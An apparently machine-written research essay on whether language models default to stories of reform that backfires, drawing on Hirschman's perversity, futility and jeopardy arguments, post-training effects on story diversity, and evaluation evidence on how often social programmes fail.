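# Do language models default to stories of reform that backfires, and do those stories lean politically?

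## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

People use large language models to write fiction, histories and explanations of public policy, often without specifying a plot. What a model writes in that case is its default, and researchers have found that the default is often a familiar plot. One such plot is the stock narrative reversal, in which an action produces the opposite of what somebody intended or expected. A backfire plot is a reversal in which a reform worsens the problem it was meant to solve. No published study appears to have counted backfire plots in model output, so it remains an open question whether models default to them and whether relying on them favours one political side.

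Suppose someone asks a model for a short story about a town that adopts rent control, a legal cap on what landlords may charge, without saying how the policy turns out. In the model's story, landlords sell up or let their buildings decay, and a family that campaigned for the cap ends up unable to find a flat at any price. The same person then asks for a story about a town that abolishes rent control, again leaving the outcome open. In that story, builders put up new flats and rents fall. The two prompts form a matched pair, meaning they are alike except for the political side of their subject. In many countries people associate rent control with the left and its abolition with the right, which makes the first reform left-coded and the second right-coded.

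### Three separate claims

Someone who concludes from the two stories that the model leans right, and that its readers will too, is making three claims that the stories don't establish. The first is about frequency: the model writes backfire plots more often than some stated baseline. The second is about asymmetry: the plot falls more often on one side's reforms. The third is about readers: the stories change what people think.

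Suppose the model writes 100 stories for each prompt, and human writers given the same prompts make the reform backfire in 30 out of 100 stories for either reform. The model's backfire rate is the share of its stories in which the reform worsens the problem it was meant to solve. If that rate is 60% for both prompts, the claim about frequency is true and the claim about asymmetry is false. The model makes reforms backfire more often than human writers do, but equally often for both reforms. If the rate is 45% for adopting rent control and 15% for abolishing it, the average is 30%, the same as the human rate, so the model shows no overall excess. But the asymmetry gap (the rate for left-coded reforms minus the rate for right-coded ones) is 30 percentage points.

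Neither pattern shows how the stories affect readers. People can enjoy a story about a ruined town without changing their minds about rents. And if one vivid story is enough to shift opinion, a model could do that even if its output matched human writing in every respect.

"More often" also needs a baseline. The two obvious ones are the record of real policy outcomes and human writing from the same prompts. Stories usually rely on conflict, so human authors may depict reforms failing more often than they do in reality, and a model could then depict failure more often than it happens but less often than human authors do. The record of outcomes seems the better baseline for a policy explainer, and human fiction the better one for a short story. The choice also affects how to interpret a political lean, since a gap between left-coded and right-coded reforms might only reflect a difference in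 how those reforms have turned out.

The prompt also complicates the comparison, because it shapes the story no matter who writes it. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) compared 51,240 stories that five models had written from 10,248 shared prompts, using 213 narrative features. Stories by two different models from the same prompt were about 41% closer together than stories from different prompts with similar content. Sedaghat Payam avoids calling the remaining similarity a tendency of the models independent of their prompts. If five models all write that rent control ruins the town, the phrase "adopts rent control" in the prompt may be part of the reason.

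The natural check is to compare model stories with stories people wrote from the same prompt, but such human stories are hard to find. Sedaghat Payam's analysis took its stories from *StoryScope* (2026), which also includes human-written fiction and found that model stories cluster together while human stories vary more. However, *StoryScope* derived its prompts from the human stories, so the human writers were not responding to an open prompt. Sedaghat Payam left the human stories out for that reason.

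### What counts as a backfire

A text contains a backfire plot when a reform takes effect, the problem it addresses gets worse, and the text presents the reform as the reason. If a town caps rents and everyone's housing then gets worse because the mill closes, the story doesn't count. Aristotle set a similar condition for reversal, which he described in *Poetics* as a change by which the action "veers round to its opposite". He insisted that the turn should happen because of the earlier events and not merely after them. In his example, a messenger comes to free Oedipus from his fears and, by revealing who Oedipus is, does the reverse.

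The policymakers and evaluators interviewed for *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* made similar distinctions between counterproductive policies, ineffective policies and policies with by-products. Their example of a counterproductive policy was Scared Straight, which took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. They called reorganisations of Britain's National Health Service ineffective. Their example of a by-product was a smoking ban's unexpected and welcome early effect on cardiac deaths.

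An ineffective reform in the rent-control town would leave rents where they were. That story may be just as discouraging as one about a backfire, but it makes a different argument. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first argument futility and the second perversity, and he named a third, jeopardy. A reform can also achieve its aim but do harm elsewhere, as when rents stay down but the town collects less tax and closes its library. *Locating and testing the healthy context paradox* calls this a "harmful externality". It reserves "paradoxical effect" for an intervention that worsens the outcome it targets, and only this effect matches the backfire plot.

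Of the plots that resemble a backfire, defeat by opponents is the easiest to mistake for one, because the town ends up worse off in both. If landlords win a lawsuit that strikes down a rent cap and rents jump, the reform has failed, but the moral is that the cap needed defending, which is close to the opposite of a backfire's moral. *Predicting What Will Happen When You Intervene* draws the underlying distinction. In what it calls offsetting, an intervention does some good while other causes do more harm, and matters might have been worse without it. In self-defeat, the intervention itself harms its target by a second route, as when social workers' help makes parents feel unable to act for themselves. A backfire plot is self-defeat in which the harm outweighs the good.

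Some cases are hard to classify under any definition of backfire. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* describes a trial in which a British school improvement programme, Achievement for All, had no effect on attendance and a paradoxical effect on reading progress. Whether the programme backfired depends on which problem one names beforehand. An anti-bullying scheme can help a school as a whole but leave the children who are still bullied worse off. Similarly, in a story about rent control, sitting tenants may gain while newcomers find nothing to rent. Whether that is a backfire depends on whose housing problem the cap was meant to solve. Answering that question one way for stories about adopting rent control and another way for stories about abolishing it would be enough to create a gap between their backfire counts.

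### Where a model's defaults come from

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) report an unusually clear example of a default in *Echoes in AI*. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 16 a bakery served as a landmark, though the opening mentions neither.

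Such regularities start in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The training text is a huge collection, mostly from the web, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Patterns that are common in the training text become common in the output. A model's initial tilt on rent control would therefore depend on whether most writing about it dwelt on its failures or celebrated tenants' victories.

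Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then refines this model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples, such as requests paired with good replies. They then use preference training, in which people or automated raters compare answers to the same request and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

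*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters still gave higher marks for helpfulness to text that was more typical according to a base model. Under the standard mathematics of preference training, the trained model gives each answer of equal quality a probability proportional to its base-model probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is how strongly raters favour typical text and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so answers that were already common become more common.

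A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows why this matters for political slant. Suppose a base model ends the story of adoption badly 55% of the time and the story of abolition badly 45% of the time, and raters think good and bad endings are equally well written. With γ equal to 2, those rates become about 60% and 40%. The asymmetry gap doubles from 10 points to about 20 while the average backfire rate stays the same, even though no rater has expressed an opinion about rent control. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but isn't a forecast, because it treats each ending as a single text, whereas a real model spreads it over many different stories. Raters' political preferences would have a separate effect. Barolo notes evidence that preference training amplifies liberal leanings, which might well favour happier endings for the rent cap.

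Training stages other than preference training can also narrow a model's output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. Out of 16 stories per prompt, the estimated number that were effectively distinct in meaning fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after post-training, even though a language model used as a judge chose the later stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Averaged over 15 tasks, one version of Olmo lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. The later stories still differed in what they logically asserted, so a drop in this kind of variety need not mean that they all end the same way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models,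 on some data, are instead more varied than the writing they should match.

The last step is sampling. A trained model supplies probabilities, and the software around it picks one token, appends it and repeats. If a story reaches the point where rents either "rose", at 55%, or "fell", at 45%, software that always takes the likeliest token will write "rose" every time, turning a slight tilt into a uniform default. Most systems instead draw at random, with a setting called temperature that sharpens the probabilities when low and flattens them when high. Raising the temperature brings the two words closer to even but never puts "fell" ahead, because, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at each step. Each story is one draw among many possible ones, so measuring how often a model writes about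 reform that backfires requires repeated sampling.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The closest evidence on how often models write about reform that backfires comes from large collections of model-written stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had the OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, and found the same plot almost everywhere: the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reviving tradition. So a model can have a strong default plot that implies a view of change. But the study does not count reforms that fail, and the plot it found is compatible with any backfire rate. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a more plainly political default, but does not compare reforms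 from two political sides. In stories about noncitizens, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini favour a hero's journey towards economic assimilation and marginalise irregular migration status.

Tests of political slant provide mostly indirect evidence about asymmetry. Most of them ask a model to label texts or fill in questionnaires, as *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) notes, and do not examine how it frames what it writes. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many of these studies have poor methods, but concludes that the left-wing lean is real because so many of them agree. Agreement among studies that share a weakness is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even a sound questionnaire result would not show what plots a model writes. A model that endorses rent control when asked for an opinion may still write a story in which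 rent control ruins a town.

Records of how real reforms turned out can supply a baseline, but they don't show what a model writes. Testing the claim about readers requires experiments in which some people read a backfire story, others read one with a different ending, and researchers compare their views afterwards. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a suitable measure, though with a different treatment. After exposure to a model set up to favour either duty-based or consequence-based moral reasoning, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated how far they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. Such an experiment can show that a text changed readers' opinions, but the counts are needed to estimate how often people encounter such texts in ordinary use.

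## Is the story of the backfiring reform a conservative story?

If the backfire plot were inherently right-wing, a model that wrote it too often would lean right whatever reforms it wrote about, and researchers would not need to compare one side's reforms with the other's. The economist Hirschman (1988) made the best-known case for that view in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture he gave while writing *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (1991). He started from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of how citizenship grew in the West, with civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and social welfare in the twentieth. Hirschman observed that each advance had provoked a fierce reaction, and that the opponents kept making the same three arguments, which he named perversity, futility and jeopardy.

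### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman traced perversity, the argument behind the backfire plot, to the French Revolution. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790, before the Terror, that the dream of equality and the rights of man would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". After the Revolution led to dictatorship, first under the Committee of Public Safety and then under Napoleon, other writers generalized his prediction into a law. The German economist Adam Müller concluded that people who act without religion cannot break their chains without sinking into deeper slavery. Joseph de Maistre credited the outcome to Divine Providence. He argued that an early counter-revolution would have put only a few great criminals on trial, whereas the revolutionaries, left to themselves, killed one another in far larger numbers.

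Hirschman thought the perversity argument appealed to opponents of reform partly for tactical reasons. The public often approves of a reform's aim, such as liberty or the relief of poverty. Opponents then endorse the aim, sincerely or not, instead of attacking it, and argue that the reform will defeat it.

Futility is the claim that a reform changes only the surface of society. In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, Shorten (2015) summarises Hirschman's main example, the extension of the vote. The theorists Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Roberto Michels held that democracy changed appearances but left the division between rulers and ruled intact.

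Jeopardy is the claim that a reform, even a desirable one, endangers something earlier reformers achieved. Critics of the welfare state have relied on it heavily, and Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* is a standard example. Hirschman broke Hayek's argument into four steps: people can agree on only a few common tasks; democratic government depends on consent; democracy is therefore possible only while the state sticks to those few tasks; and a state that takes on more can do so only by coercion, and will destroy both liberty and democracy.

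Critics also made perversity arguments against the welfare state, and economists supplied a mechanism. If a government caps the price of bread, millers may sell their flour for other uses and bakers may sell bread on the black market, so the average price may rise. If it sets a minimum wage, employers may hire fewer people, and workers' income may fall. Hirschman replied that none of this is certain, since a higher wage might also raise productivity. If a minimum wage raises hourly pay by 10% and employers cut hours by 3%, workers as a group earn about 7% more, and the lost hours are a side effect. The law backfires as a way of raising workers' income only if employers cut hours by more than about 9%, because only then do total earnings fall.

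Hirschman expected most policies to resemble the 3% case. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless, but are unlikely to raise total deaths. He also argued that governments make policy in small repeated steps and can correct a measure that starts to backfire. These are reasons to doubt that backfires are common, but only records of outcomes can show how common they are. Writers have kept using the plot long after the policies they first used it against had ended. The English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws "the arch-creator of distress" in 1833, and in 1984 the American author Charles Murray made the same charge against modern welfare programmes.

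### When the arguments conflict

The extension of the vote attracted both perversity and futility arguments. Gustave Le Bon, who wrote a best-selling book about crowds in 1895, warned that democracy would turn into rule by bureaucracy as parliaments passed ever more laws to protect equality and liberty. Mosca and Pareto thought the vote changed nothing about who ruled. The two arguments conflict, because a reform that changes nothing can't make matters worse. In the lecture, Hirschman thought that different critics generally made them, but in the book, as Shorten explains, he allowed for one person using both in the same debate. Such a critic begins with futility and switches to perversity or jeopardy if the reform visibly has effects.

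The two arguments don't contradict each other if they concern different effects. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, Sunstein (2022) discusses a dispute over nudges, such as reminders and default options, which steer people but leave them free to choose. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that nudges aimed at individuals achieve little and draw support away from systemic reforms that would achieve more. Both claims can be true, because a nudge could do a little good directly but more harm by reducing support for those reforms.

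A model can produce a version of the contradiction that a single author would probably notice. Suppose it writes 100 stories about a rent cap, and the cap ruins the town in 40 of them and leaves rents unchanged in another 40. Each story may be coherent, since the stories can be set in different towns, but together they imply incompatible accounts of how rent caps work. Both groups share the moral that the town shouldn't have bothered, yet the backfire rate would be 40% because it leaves out the stories in which the cap does nothing.

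According to Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the futility argument is easy to believe but gives people only a weak reason to oppose a reform, because a pointless measure has no important consequences to fear. The perversity argument gives them a strong reason, but unless they already want to believe it, they need some experience that makes the predicted disaster credible.

### What reformers say in return

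While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had stock arguments of their own. In an essay for The American Prospect, he set them against the original three. The answer to perversity is imminent danger, the claim that disaster will follow unless society acts at once. The answer to futility is that history is on the reformers' side, and the answer to jeopardy is mutual support, the claim that a new reform will strengthen earlier ones.

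A low backfire rate doesn't prove that a model is neutral. A model might default to stories in which a town council rejects a rent cap and tenants riot, an old landlord accepts that times have changed, or a rent cap leaves families with enough money to save the library. Its backfire rate for left-coded reforms would be near zero, but it would still be relying on stock plots that favour one side.

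Hirschman urged reformers to show restraint, and ranked their three arguments by how easily they could give them up. The claim of imminent danger was the easiest, since the collapse of communism had made the threat of revolution less convincing. The appeal to history came next, because events now seemed to be going against people who believed history was on their side. The claim that reforms support one another was the hardest, because sometimes they do. He worried that people who see no possible conflict between a reform and their other values may turn against those values when a conflict appears, and gave the example of Heinrich von Kleist's novella *Michael Kohlhaas*, in which a man's passion for justice makes him a criminal. The claim of imminent danger can also be true. A review in the conservative magazine Chronicles gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land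 reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

The same essay advises reformers to watch for perverse effects without letting the search paralyse them. When American policymakers considered deducting child support automatically from absent parents' wages, a memorandum listed ways the policy might go wrong. Fathers might press women to have abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman pointed out that being able to imagine such reactions is very little evidence of how often they would occur. This matters for fiction as well as policy, because a story needs only one father who disappears and, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to estimate how many would.

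Meldolesi (2020) quotes Hirschman in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!* recalling that the chapter on progressive rhetoric had made his treatment "more even-handed". Hirschman wanted a new title that referred to intransigence, but his American publisher objected, and only the Italian, Brazilian and Mexican editions used one. He still regarded the original three arguments as most typical of conservatives.

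### Criticisms and replies

In The Mises Review's *A Propensity to Self-Subversion, by Albert Hirschman* (1996), the free-market writer David Gordon objects that classifying an argument does not refute it. Conservatives may have predicted backfires for two centuries and still be right about a particular reform. Hirschman had conceded this in a passage Gordon quotes. According to Sunstein, Hirschman still held that there is a presumption against the standard arguments, because people apply them almost routinely to very different situations.

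That reply is partly right, but it establishes less than Hirschman wanted. Suppose critics predict a backfire for 90% of the reforms that go on to backfire and for 90% of those that don't. Their prediction is then no evidence that a reform will backfire, but it is no evidence that the reform will work either. The same is true when a model uses the backfire plot in a policy explainer whatever the facts are. It may be right about rent control, but only by luck. Sunstein's remedy is to test each claim, and he accepts that a few nudges do worsen the problem they address.

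Gordon also complains that the scheme covers too much, because someone who opposes a measure without attacking its aim can do little except argue that it will fail, have the opposite effect or require giving up too much. If Gordon is right, anyone can use these three arguments, so using them doesn't show that someone is conservative.

Critics also question whether Burke's argument, the founding example of the conservative backfire story, is really a backfire story. Dunn reads Burke as warning that a democratic reconstruction of the state would destroy existing civil rights, which is closer to jeopardy than to perversity. Gordon argued in The Mises Review that Burke thought the revolutionaries had destructive goals from the start and achieved them.

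Shorten objects instead that Hirschman described conservatism and called it reaction. In Shorten's account, reactionaries rely on indignation, decadence and conspiracy, and they appeal to emotion and the speaker's character as much as they reason about consequences. A story about a fine old town that outsiders have secretly corrupted would fit that description even if it contained no reform. Counting stories of backfiring reform would therefore miss some stories that clearly lean right.

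### Backfire stories about the right's reforms

Truthout's *The Smugness of Unintended Consequences* goes further than Hirschman did, claiming that these rhetorical devices can exist only in opposition to a progressive reform. But Hirschman wrote in a note to the lecture that groups out of power generally make such arguments, and that progressives may use them against conservatives in power. In an early example from his history, Benjamin Constant feared in 1797 that the reaction against the Jacobins' excesses would produce far worse ones.

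In another of Hirschman's examples, conservatives and radicals attacked the same reform. Colombia's Law 200 of 1936 was a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners, but both sides said it had led landowners to evict their tenants and so created landless labourers. Hirschman grew suspicious of how automatically people repeated this story, checked the historical record and concluded that they had defamed the law.

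People can also use the plot to argue for a stronger reform. Sunstein describes Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes's criticism of automatic enrolment in American pension plans. Enrolment brings in more savers, but many stay at the default contribution of 3% when they would otherwise have chosen to save more, so total savings can fall. Bubb and Pildes conclude that governments should rely more on mandates. The futility argument also appears on both the left and the right. Lenin dismissed liberal democracy as a dictatorship of exploiters, but the political theorist Joseph Femia points out that thinkers on the right were the first to denounce its institutions as fraudulent.

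Austerity is a clear case of a right-coded reform that critics on the left expect to backfire. Governments cut spending to reduce the burden of public debt, and the critics argue that the cuts shrink the economy and make the burden heavier. In an economy with an output of 100 and a debt of 120, a spending cut of 1 might lower output by 1 and tax revenue by 0.4. The government would borrow 0.6 less, so its debt would be 119.4. But output would be 99, so debt would rise from 120% to 120.6% of output. With an initial debt of 50, the same cut would lower the ratio slightly. As with the minimum wage, the mechanism is plausible, and whether the reform backfires depends on the numbers.

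Critics of the drug war argue that police raids make drugs scarcer and more expensive. If users keep buying nearly as much, they spend more in total, and the cartels that survive the raids grow richer. People on the left often tell this story, but the free-market economist Milton Friedman also argued that prohibition protected the cartels. Which side the story favours depends on the country and the period.

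The left and the right can both tell a backfire story about the same episode of deregulation. In the early 1980s the US Congress loosened the rules on savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, to help them out of financial trouble. Many took bigger risks, and more than a thousand failed, at great cost to taxpayers. People on the left often say that deregulation ruined the lenders it was meant to rescue. Many free-market critics instead blame deposit insurance, a government guarantee meant to keep the system stable, because it let managers take risks without scaring off depositors.

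The people who tell these stories accept a popular aim, such as lower debt, less drug trafficking or sound banks, and argue that the measure meant to achieve it has the opposite effect. Hirschman attributed this tactic to reactionaries because he was studying two centuries in which progressives had set most of the popular aims. Anyone who opposes a measure with a popular aim can use the same tactic, whatever their politics.

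The politics of a collection of backfire stories depends on whose reforms fail and how often. Even with no asymmetry gap, a model that made most reforms backfire would hurt the left where it is proposing new programmes and the right where it is trying to dismantle them. The mix of requests also matters. If users ask for 900 stories about left-coded reforms and 100 about right-coded ones, a model that makes 40% of each backfire will produce 360 stories in which the left's reforms fail and 40 in which the right's do, even though it treats the two sides alike.

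### Theories that tie plots to politics

In *Metahistory* (1973), the historian Hayden White argued that historians turn events into stories by giving them one of four kinds of plot, and that each kind has an affinity with a political outlook. In his scheme, romance, in which a hero triumphs over the world, goes with anarchism, and tragedy goes with radicalism. Comedy, which ends in reconciliation, goes with conservatism. Satire, in which people turn out to be captives of a world they hoped to master, goes with liberalism.

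The backfire plot is closest to satire, although a reformer destroyed by her own reform could also be a tragic figure. White paired neither satire nor tragedy with conservatism. He paired conservatism with comedy, which is closer to the plot Rettberg and Wigers found in gpt-4o-mini's stories, where a small town resolves a minor conflict by reviving tradition. But White was describing nineteenth-century historians and philosophers of history, and he treated the pairings as affinities that a writer could depart from. He read Jacob Burckhardt, for example, as a satirist with conservative politics. White's scheme is a reason to doubt that the backfire plot is inherently conservative, but it is a poor basis for inferring a model's politics from its plots.

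In *Policy Paradox*, first published in 1988, the political scientist Deborah Stone describes stories that people tell to win arguments about policy. In a story of decline, things were once good but have got worse, and something must now be done. In a story of control, people discover that they can change something they had accepted as fate. A backfire plot usually begins with the promise of control and ends in decline. It can also move from decline to control, as when campaigners say that austerity caused a slump and that a new government could end it.

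Stone also distinguished stories by the cause they assign to a problem. The cause is inadvertent if a deliberate act led to harm that nobody intended, and intentional if somebody wanted the harm. This difference can make the asymmetry gap misleading. Suppose a model portrays left-wing reformers as kind people who blunder, and right-wing reformers as cynics who get what they want while tenants suffer. Only the left-wing reforms would count as backfires, since the right-wing ones did what the reformers intended. The gap would suggest a lean to the right, although the stories were harsher about the right.

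### Reversals that turn out well

A reversal can also be good. In a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton warned against equating unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones. He traced such consequences to ignorance, error, a preoccupation with immediate interests, values that stop people from looking further ahead, and predictions that change what they predict. One of his examples was Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists who spread the forecast encouraged workers to organise, which let them bargain for better conditions and helped to prevent what Marx had predicted.

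The idea that selfish or evil aims can have good results was well established before Burke wrote about France. Adam Smith had argued that self-interest can make a whole society richer, and Goethe's devil calls himself part of a force that wills evil and produces good. Hirschman suggested that Burke reversed this familiar pattern, so that good aims produced evil. He added that people pay little attention to welcome side effects because they create no problems to solve.

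Two decades before the lecture, Hirschman's *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) built a theory around a benign reversal. The Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, depended on bamboo for about 85% of its raw material. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The mill imported pulp for a time, then set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across the region and began researching other fast-growing plants. Its planners would probably never have started if they had known the bamboo would die. Hirschman inferred that people underestimate their own creativity, and will take on a hard task only if they underestimate its difficulty by a similar amount. He called the mechanism that conceals the difficulty the hiding hand.

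Later research suggests that this happy reversal is the exception. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, compared Hirschman's 11 projects with 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, using construction costs and first-year benefits. They looked for projects whose costs exceeded their estimates but whose benefits exceeded theirs by more. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, puts the share that fit Hirschman's pattern at about a fifth. More often, planners had been too optimistic about both costs and benefits, a result that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call malevolent.

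One of Hirschman's defenders, Lavagnon Ika, got the opposite result by asking World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory. Flyvbjerg objected that people tend to remember outcomes as better than they were, and that Ika's seven-point scale had four grades for success and three for failure. Measured costs and benefits are better evidence than these ratings, but they come from infrastructure projects, and a railway can disappoint its planners without making transport worse. The Karnaphuli mill itself eventually failed. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect that Hirschman, who liked happy endings, told his stories well enough to convince himself.

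## How often reforms fail, and how often the news says they do

Evaluations of social programmes come closer to measuring backfires than Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's figures for infrastructure projects do. A good evaluator compares people who took part with similar people who didn't, and can tell whether the programme helped, did harm or had no detectable effect. If programmes usually did harm, a model that described reforms as backfiring in its policy explainers would be accurate.

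### The iron law and the trials

The American sociologist Peter Rossi made the best-known generalisation about such evaluations in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987). His "iron law" holds that the expected effect of any large social programme, as evaluators measure it, is zero. Rossi meant that most evaluators had found little or no effect, though the law would also hold if half of all programmes helped and the other half did as much harm. He knew of only a few evaluators who had found effects in the wrong direction, and he listed many exceptions to the law, such as the American old-age pension system and Medicare, which had greatly improved older people's lives.

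In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), Rossi told a conference that he no longer wanted anyone to take the law seriously as stated. He said he had done no empirical research for it and had only formed an impression from reading many evaluations. He still believed that most evaluators found no effect or a marginal one. People had kept reading the original paper largely because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan kept quoting it at federal officials.

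Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, draws on a survey of 122 randomised trials in crime and justice, in which researchers decided by lot who would receive a programme. In 29 of them (24%), the programme had a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. In 77 (63%), the estimate was at least in the right direction. A programme that does nothing will produce an estimate in the wrong direction about half the time, so the other 45 trials cannot all be assumed to have backfired.

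Clear harm is much rarer. Of 574 crime prevention studies covered by 15 systematic reviews, 22 (about 4%) found harmful effects. Boot camps and drug courts accounted for the largest share of those 22 studies, and about two-thirds of the 22 were unpublished.

Education trials had similar results. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) analysed 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*. The trials came from a British and an American funder that both publish every result. The average gain was 0.06 standard deviations, about a quarter of a year's gain on a reading test at around age ten or eleven. The benefit was statistically significant in 23% of the trials. When Lortie-Forgues and Inglis compared the hypotheses of a benefit and no effect, the evidence favoured no effect in 38% of the trials and was inconclusive in 40%.

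That comparison had no separate category for harm, and the trials were poorly suited to detecting it. The worst estimate in the collection was −0.16, and the average trial had a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. At that precision, only a result about as bad as the worst one would have counted as clear harm. Small harms and small benefits could both be more common than the counts suggest.

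In *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024) did separate the outcomes of 148 evaluations from a $1.4 billion American programme that paid schools, universities and charities to test new ideas. They called a result positive if students had at least one significant gain and no significant loss, negative if the reverse was true, mixed if there were both, and null if there were neither. Thirty-nine projects (26%) had positive results. The journalist Jill Barshay put the failure rate at 74% in The Hechinger Report's *Only a quarter of federally funded education innovations benefited students, report says*.

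That 74% includes every project without a positive result, whether it made no difference, had mixed effects, did harm or never had an adequate test. About a quarter of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a conclusion. Barshay explains this further down and adds that null was the most common result among the properly tested projects and that only "a small handful" left students worse off. According to Mohammed, in *Digging deeper into the i3 Grant evaluation*, an earlier review of the first 67 projects found that one had negative effects and 18 lacked the evidence for a causal claim, which makes one known backfire in 49 usable evaluations.

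A null result doesn't necessarily mean that a reform failed. Most school trials compare a new programme with whatever schools were already doing, so finding no effect could mean that both worked equally well, as the Education Endowment Foundation's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* points out. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funds many of the American trials, calls it simplistic to describe such trials as failures. Still, Jacob's *A framework for learning from null results* cites a review in which only 7 of 77 American education trials without major flaws found positive effects, while the rest found weak or null ones.

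Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme that costs about $10,000 per student and received an i3 grant, may be a real backfire. In a randomised trial, it greatly improved first graders' reading. But a follow-up study found that by fourth grade the tutored children were reading far worse than similar children who had not been tutored. Henry May, who worked on both studies, suggested to The Hechinger Report that the children had memorised simple words without learning the phonics they needed later. The organisation behind the programme replied that the programme does teach phonics, and that three-quarters of the participants had left the study by fourth grade. If the remaining quarter were not typical, the tutoring may not have done harm.

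### What evaluators don't test

Under another of Rossi's half-serious rules, the "zinc law", evaluators test only the programmes that are likely to fail. Nobody had rigorously evaluated Social Security, he noted, because everyone thought it obvious that pensions raised retired people's incomes. Nobody doubted that guaranteed incomes would give poor people money either, so researchers ran experiments to measure suspected side effects, such as people working less or divorcing more. A collection of evaluations may therefore contain too few obvious successes and too many studies of suspected harms.

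Funders and journals, by contrast, favour successes. The i3 programme gave its largest grants to strategies with evidence behind them, and 56% of those projects had positive results, compared with 15% of the projects that tested new ideas. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in journals with 126 trials that covered 23 million people and included everything two large American nudge units had run. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

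A single success can also mislead. Rossi listed a Minneapolis experiment among the exceptions to his iron law. It found that suspects whom police arrested after a domestic violence call were less likely to reoffend over the next six months. The result helped persuade states across the country to make arrest mandatory. The National Institute of Justice then paid for six more experiments, and Stevenson reports that only one found a significant benefit.

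Measures that change places seem to have a stronger record than programmes that try to change individuals, which Rossi thought were especially likely to fail. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures such as policing crime hot spots and improving neglected urban areas. Most had meaningful effects, usually modest to moderate in size. They also didn't push much crime into nearby streets, though critics often expect this to undermine such measures. In a reply to Stevenson, Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* argues that trials have made a big difference to criminal justice and that giving them up would be a mistake.

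The larger gap is that trials cover only some kinds of reform. Researchers can randomly assign teenagers to a job-training course, but they cannot pilot a change to a whole political or economic system. Rent control, tax cuts and privatisation are therefore largely missing from these collections. The crime trials include both tough measures, such as boot camps, and supportive ones, such as counselling, and most programmes of either kind had little lasting effect. These results give no obvious reason for one side's programmes to backfire more often in a model's stories. But the trials are weak evidence about left and right, and they don't cover most of the reforms that parties fight elections over.

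### Sam Peltzman and the seat belt

Outside these collections, people often argue about backfires one policy at a time. In a study published in 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the US government's 1960s safety standards for new cars, which covered seat belts and other protective equipment, had not reduced road deaths overall. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises his argument that drivers have a "demand for risk", so they drive less carefully when cars become safer, and extra deaths among people outside the cars cancel out the lives saved inside.

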